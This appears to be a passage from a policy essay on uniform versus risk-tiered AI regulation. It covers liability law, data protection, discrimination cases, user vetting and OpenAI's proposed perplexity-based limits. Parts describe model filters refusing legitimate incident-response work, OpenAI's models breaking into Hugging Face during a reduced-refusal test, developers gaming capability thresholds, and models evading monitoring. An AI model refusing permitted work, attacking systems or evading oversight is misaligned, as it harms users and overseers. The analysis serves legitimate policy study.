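Several laws already apply to AI systems whatever their risk tier. Most take effect when something happens, such as an injury, the use of someone's personal data or an unfair rejection, so nobody has to predict how risky a system is. Uniform technical safeguards, such as filters that treat every user alike, impose burdens before anything has gone wrong.

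### Liability for defective software

The European Union's rewritten product liability law, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), covers software, including AI. Manufacturers must pay for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, as Inside Privacy explains. An injured person must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the damage. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, there must be a business inside it from which the injured person can claim, according to EUbusiness.

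The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm. A European family could therefore sue the maker of a companion chatbot, even though the AI Act imposes few duties on such products. But the directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so an applicant whom Larch ranked unfairly would have to rely on other laws. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make some of those claims easier, but dropped it in 2025.

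Courts can presume that a product is defective when its technology is so complex that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, or when the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Such rules probably include the AI Act's high-risk duties. If so, the uniform law will be somewhat stricter for systems in the higher tier.

The manufacturer bears the cost, and passes some of it on to insurers and customers:

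expected payments = chance of harm × damages × chance that victims claim and win

If a product has a 1% chance each year of causing €1 million of damage, and victims win compensation half the time, its maker can expect to pay an average of €5,000 a year. For a product with a hundredth of that risk, the average is €50. The expected payment is roughly proportional to the risk, an advantage over rules that require someone to sort products into tiers in advance.

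Liability works badly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Larch's developer, with yearly revenue of $60 million, would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a $5 billion disaster. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it little more reason to prevent that disaster than to prevent one a tenth as large.

The directive's results can't be judged yet because it applies only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found many countries behind schedule in writing it into national law. A substantial update can bring an older product under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Because AI developers update their products often, many existing ones may soon be covered.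 Developers can't escape liability simply by not updating, since Reed Smith notes that missing security updates can themselves be a defect.

### Personal data, labels and discrimination

European data protection law, in force since 2018, applies whenever an organisation processes personal data. The organisation that decides how to use the data must have a legal basis for using it, collect no more than it needs, and let people see and correct what it holds. It must also assess the impact of high-risk processing, so the law adds a risk-based tier to its uniform duties.

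The law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they significantly affect someone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision when the lender relies heavily on it. Whoever runs the loan chatbot from the earlier example would therefore already have duties to the people it scores, although the AI Act's high-risk requirements won't apply to the chatbot before December 2027.

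Regulators have sometimes enforced the law quickly. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and the service returned about a month later, after OpenAI added an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. A few weeks before the block, the authority had acted against Replika, a companion chatbot, partly because of the danger to children. It fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025. Enforcement has been much weaker against Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from pictures on the internet. The Dutch authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024 and observed that earlier fines from other countries did not seem to have changed the company's behaviour.

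China has had a uniform labelling rule since September 2025. Services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public must add a label that people can notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label. If it is missing, they must mark the post as possibly AI-generated if the user has declared it, or as suspected AI-generated if the platform has found other signs. AI services and platforms pay for this, and users have to declare AI-generated material when they post it.

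A screenshot removes metadata, so the rule depends heavily on honest users and on detection software that makes mistakes. The Chinese regulator runs campaigns against unlabelled content and reports how many accounts and posts it has acted on. Those counts are weak evidence of how much unlabelled material remains or whether the labels have reduced fraud.

General consumer and discrimination laws apply equally to advanced and primitive software. In 2022 the American agency that enforces employment discrimination law sued iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to the agency, one applicant discovered this by reapplying with a later date of birth and getting an interview. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. The software followed a simple age rule, so no capability test would have put it in a high tier.

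In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars to a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The airline could not avoid liability by blaming the chatbot. In both cases the company that used the software paid. These laws do reach low-tier systems, but usually only after somebody has noticed the harm and complained. Their enforcement also depends on political will. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that disadvantage a group without openly treating it differently, which is how many AI hiring tools would discriminate.

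### Basic rights for everyone

While the EU was preparing the AI Act, the digital rights group Access Now argued that lawmakers should base AI regulation on rights instead of risks, because a right binds a company whether or not anybody has rated its product dangerous. A tier scheme, by contrast, protects people only once their situation is on the list. More than 100 civil society organisations later called for changes to the proposed Act, including ways for people to complain and obtain redress, and accessibility requirements for every AI system.

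In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed a limited uniform duty for the AI Act. Everyone covered by the Act would have had to make their best efforts to follow six general principles, including human oversight, privacy, transparency and fairness. The final Act has similar principles only in its preamble, as a basis for voluntary codes.

The European Commission considered binding requirements for all AI systems in 2021 but preferred to limit them to high-risk ones. It estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, excluding the cost of checking that the system complies. If one system in ten is high-risk, applying the same requirements to all systems would cost about ten times as much, and much of the extra money would be spent on systems such as spam filters and film recommenders.

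OpenAI's leaders raised a different objection in a 2023 statement on superintelligence, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. They warned against weakening the focus on superintelligence by "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar." Attention is limited, but the officials who handle ordinary data protection and discrimination cases are mostly not those who would test a frontier model.

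The cost objection is strong against giving every system a full set of high-risk duties. It is much weaker against rights to know that a computer helped reject you, to get an explanation and to complain, because a harmless product rarely triggers them. Basing these rights on the effect on a person avoids having to rate the whole product in advance, but someone would still have to decide how much an outcome must matter before the rights apply. A spam filter that deletes a job offer, for example, has affected its user quite a lot.

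### When filters stop the defenders

Technical safeguards burden legitimate users directly. OpenAI expected general friction from Astra's safeguards and warned that they could also slow, pause or stop defensive cybersecurity work and interrupt agents that had simply been running for a long time. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users may be able to review the action and continue. For companies that connect their own software to the model, the task stops, so a false alarm disrupts an automated business more than a person at a keyboard. OpenAI didn't estimate how often this would happen.

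Such filters hindered Hugging Face in July 2026, while it was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's models. Its staff first sent the attacker's commands and code to leading commercial models, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker." Staff then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events on their own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They finished in hours work that would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials outside the company.

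Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) refers to a single unnamed American model, while Hugging Face refers to several models and providers. Hugging Face doesn't report how much time it lost, and says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises having a capable model ready to run in-house before an attack.

Willison (2026) argues in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that restrictions on the best models may be making people less safe, because Chinese open-weight models appear to have no such limits and users could probably train away any that exist. He may be right that the restrictions hurt defenders, but one incident can't establish their overall effect. The attacking models were running in a test with reduced refusals, so the case provides no evidence on how often filters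 stop real criminals.

A filter's benefit depends heavily on whether criminals can switch to another model. Suppose a filter would prevent 100 attacks a year if criminals had no other model, but 80% of them can switch to an open one that serves them equally well. The filter then prevents only 20 attacks, while honest users get just as many refusals. The filter can still be worthwhile if the filtered model is much better than the alternatives, as Astra may have been at its release.

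### Sorting users instead of models

One way to reduce these refusals is to treat users differently. After the first small group of testers, OpenAI planned to give more defenders access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary users get a more restricted version. If OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, Astra refuses a broader range of its requests and OpenAI monitors more of its activity. According to Willison, Anthropic divides its models in a similar way. It restricted access to Mythos in April 2026, and its more widely available model, Fable, is more likely to refuse to turn a software flaw into an attack.

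Vetting applicants for wider access means sorting people instead of models. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 20 of them criminals, and the vetting catches 90% of the criminals but wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else. About 500 honest applicants are refused wider access. Only two criminals are approved, but each gets a far more useful tool than before.

The familiar failures can all return. A criminal can set up a company that looks like a security firm, or steal the account of someone at a real one. A student or a volunteer who maintains important software may be turned away because no employer can vouch for them. Staff may also watch trusted accounts less closely. The July break-in came from inside OpenAI, whose researchers had the fewest restrictions.

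Sorting people has advantages over sorting models. A person has an identity and a history, can go to prison, and usually can't become ten times more capable between two checks. The provider can also withdraw access as soon as it sees abuse. User tiers therefore seem reasonable for the most dangerous abilities, as long as the provider keeps monitoring approved users. Approval also has to come early. Hugging Face's attackers spread through its systems over a weekend, so a week-long review would have been too slow unless Hugging Face had already passed it.

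### Small developers and weak rules

A duty that is trivial for a large company can be ruinous for a small one. A $500,000 audit costs 0.1% of yearly revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold, 0.8% for Larch's developer, and 25% for a start-up with $2 million in revenue.

Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that Europe's data protection law led about a third of the available apps to leave. Launches of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, and some may have been collecting data they shouldn't have, so their exit wasn't a pure loss. But the fall in new apps suggests that even a rule with good aims can keep out products that people would have wanted.

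Gogia, an analyst quoted by longform.social, makes a related complaint about rules for frontier AI. Gogia says large developers help write the thresholds and audit forms that everyone else inherits, and the result can be "a moat dressed as maturity." This is a good reason to be suspicious when a large company asks for uniform rules, but it doesn't make the rules wrong.

Inexpensive checks can reduce the burden of uniform duties. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers well behind the leaders, lets them use inexpensive benchmarks to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous. The model has to score substantially below both human experts and a fixed reference, for which METR suggests the leading models of early 2024. A developer whose model fails the check moves on to thorough, more expensive evaluations and stronger safeguards. Because the compute needed for a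 given ability keeps falling, many small developers will eventually build models that exceed a fixed reference like that, and will then need the thorough evaluations.

A uniform rule set low enough to avoid burdening small developers requires little of large ones. Suppose five developers could afford safeguards that remove 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 40% of the harm from their models. A rule that all five can meet can require only a 40% reduction. If the first developer's models cause most of the harm, most of the possible benefit is lost.

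Competition can also keep protection weak among the largest companies. When Anthropic dropped its fixed levels, it admitted that the strongest safeguards "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action." Suppose a safeguard costs a company 5% of its profit directly and another 25% because customers leave for less careful rivals. If every rival had to adopt the safeguard, the company would avoid most of the 25% loss.

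The effect of a uniform rule therefore depends on which developers it covers. A rule for the leading developers alone doesn't have to suit the smallest, and it can be stricter than any leader would choose individually, because being careful no longer puts a company behind the other leaders. The rule has to be binding, though, because if each company can refuse to join, it can only be as strict as the least willing company will accept.

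### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI has made a similar proposal. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for a single measure of progress that all developers could report. He also suggested "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

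Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, developed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They describe limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" as a way to keep humanity in control, and they consider it imperative to keep developing smarter AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

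The proposed measure, perplexity, describes how well a model predicts text. Before training, software divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the model gives the correct token number i a probability of p_i, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln p_i

A lower score means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when models score between roughly 0.68 and 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be.

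As a proxy, perplexity has the advantage of measuring general ability, so it could flag a danger that nobody has written a test for. But companies divide text into tokens differently, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose the logarithms for a passage add up to 700. A company that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.70, while one whose equally good model uses 1,300 tokens scores 0.54 and appears far more advanced. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put it closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for. Dividing by the number of characters instead would correct for the difference, as long as every company used the same text and none had trained on it.

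Anthropic's chief science officer raised more serious problems on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures in return. But he objected that the score reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses what it gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predict text almost equally well, yet reach 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but reaches 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

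Kaplan also expects developers to game the score, since they could adjust training to make it look worse while keeping the model just as capable, with almost no downside. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, though he accepts that deliberately sabotaging the score would be easy. Kaplan also worries that companies would shift effort into reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models learn unintended aims. He would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Thresholds on these measures, like other thresholds, would be hardest to game if exceeding any one of them triggered the duties.

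OpenAI's proposal sets no value for the first limit and names nobody to check compliance or punish a breach. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses it as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." That is too harsh for a document that invites others to negotiate, but it does leave out the difficult parts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had found the same gap in an earlier OpenAI framework, which set out in detail how federal law would override state laws but left the measurements, thresholds and assessors largely to policymakers.

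Legislation could provide the enforcement that voluntary commitments lack. Amodei's outline for a federal law includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and the law would bind even companies that had signed nothing. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computing power, because limits on finished models let a company keep developing better methods and advance suddenly once the limits are lifted. Shared thresholds would solve only the competitive problem. Companies could still misclassify models or game the limits, and a mistake in a shared threshold would affect all of them at once.

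### What belongs in the common floor

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* compared shared safety standards with building codes and fire standards. The comparison works well for common minimum standards, since a cottage and a skyscraper both need safe wiring. Other requirements, such as pressurised stairwells, apply only to the skyscraper.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already follows this pattern for products that contain software. Every manufacturer must meet basic security requirements, which apply fully from December 2027, and must report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Most manufacturers can check their own compliance, but products such as firewalls face stricter assessment.

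A duty should apply to every system if it is cheap for the smallest developer and useful even when nobody knows how dangerous the system is. The earlier cost model gives a rough limit on what such a duty should cost. If a low-tier system is expected to cause €200 of harm a year and a duty would prevent a tenth of that, the duty is worth at most €20 a year. Automatic logging might cost that little, but an audit would cost more.

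| Duty | Suitable for every system | Better kept for higher tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A short form when a system injures someone or bypasses its restrictions | An independent investigation of the causes |
| Logging | The model version and the actions an agent takes with tools | Review of a model's reasoning while it works |
| Security | Prompt updates, access controls and isolated tests | Protection against theft by states |
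| Testing | A cheap benchmark comparison for general-purpose models | Laboratory studies and evaluators inside the company |
| Rights | An explanation and a way to complain about a significant decision | An assessment of effects on fundamental rights before use |

The cost model understates the value of reports and logs, because they also help a regulator discover that a system is in the wrong tier. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, could reconstruct it because it had a record of what the agents had done. Nobody could have predicted from a rating of Hugging Face's own models that it would need that record.

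Logging has to be narrow, because a store of private conversations is a danger and data protection law limits how long companies may keep them. The duty to log should fall on whoever runs the system, such as a company that uses a model to run agents, because a developer that publishes the model's weights can't log what strangers do with their copies.

Strict biology filters, safety cases and user vetting don't belong in the minimum rules for all models, because they cost too much and would prevent almost nothing on a weak model. Continuous monitoring of agents is a harder case. It is a broad safeguard, but at OpenAI it needs roughly 20% extra computing, which is too much to ask of every small company. If that figure fell to 1%, there would be little reason to exempt any agent that can act on the internet.
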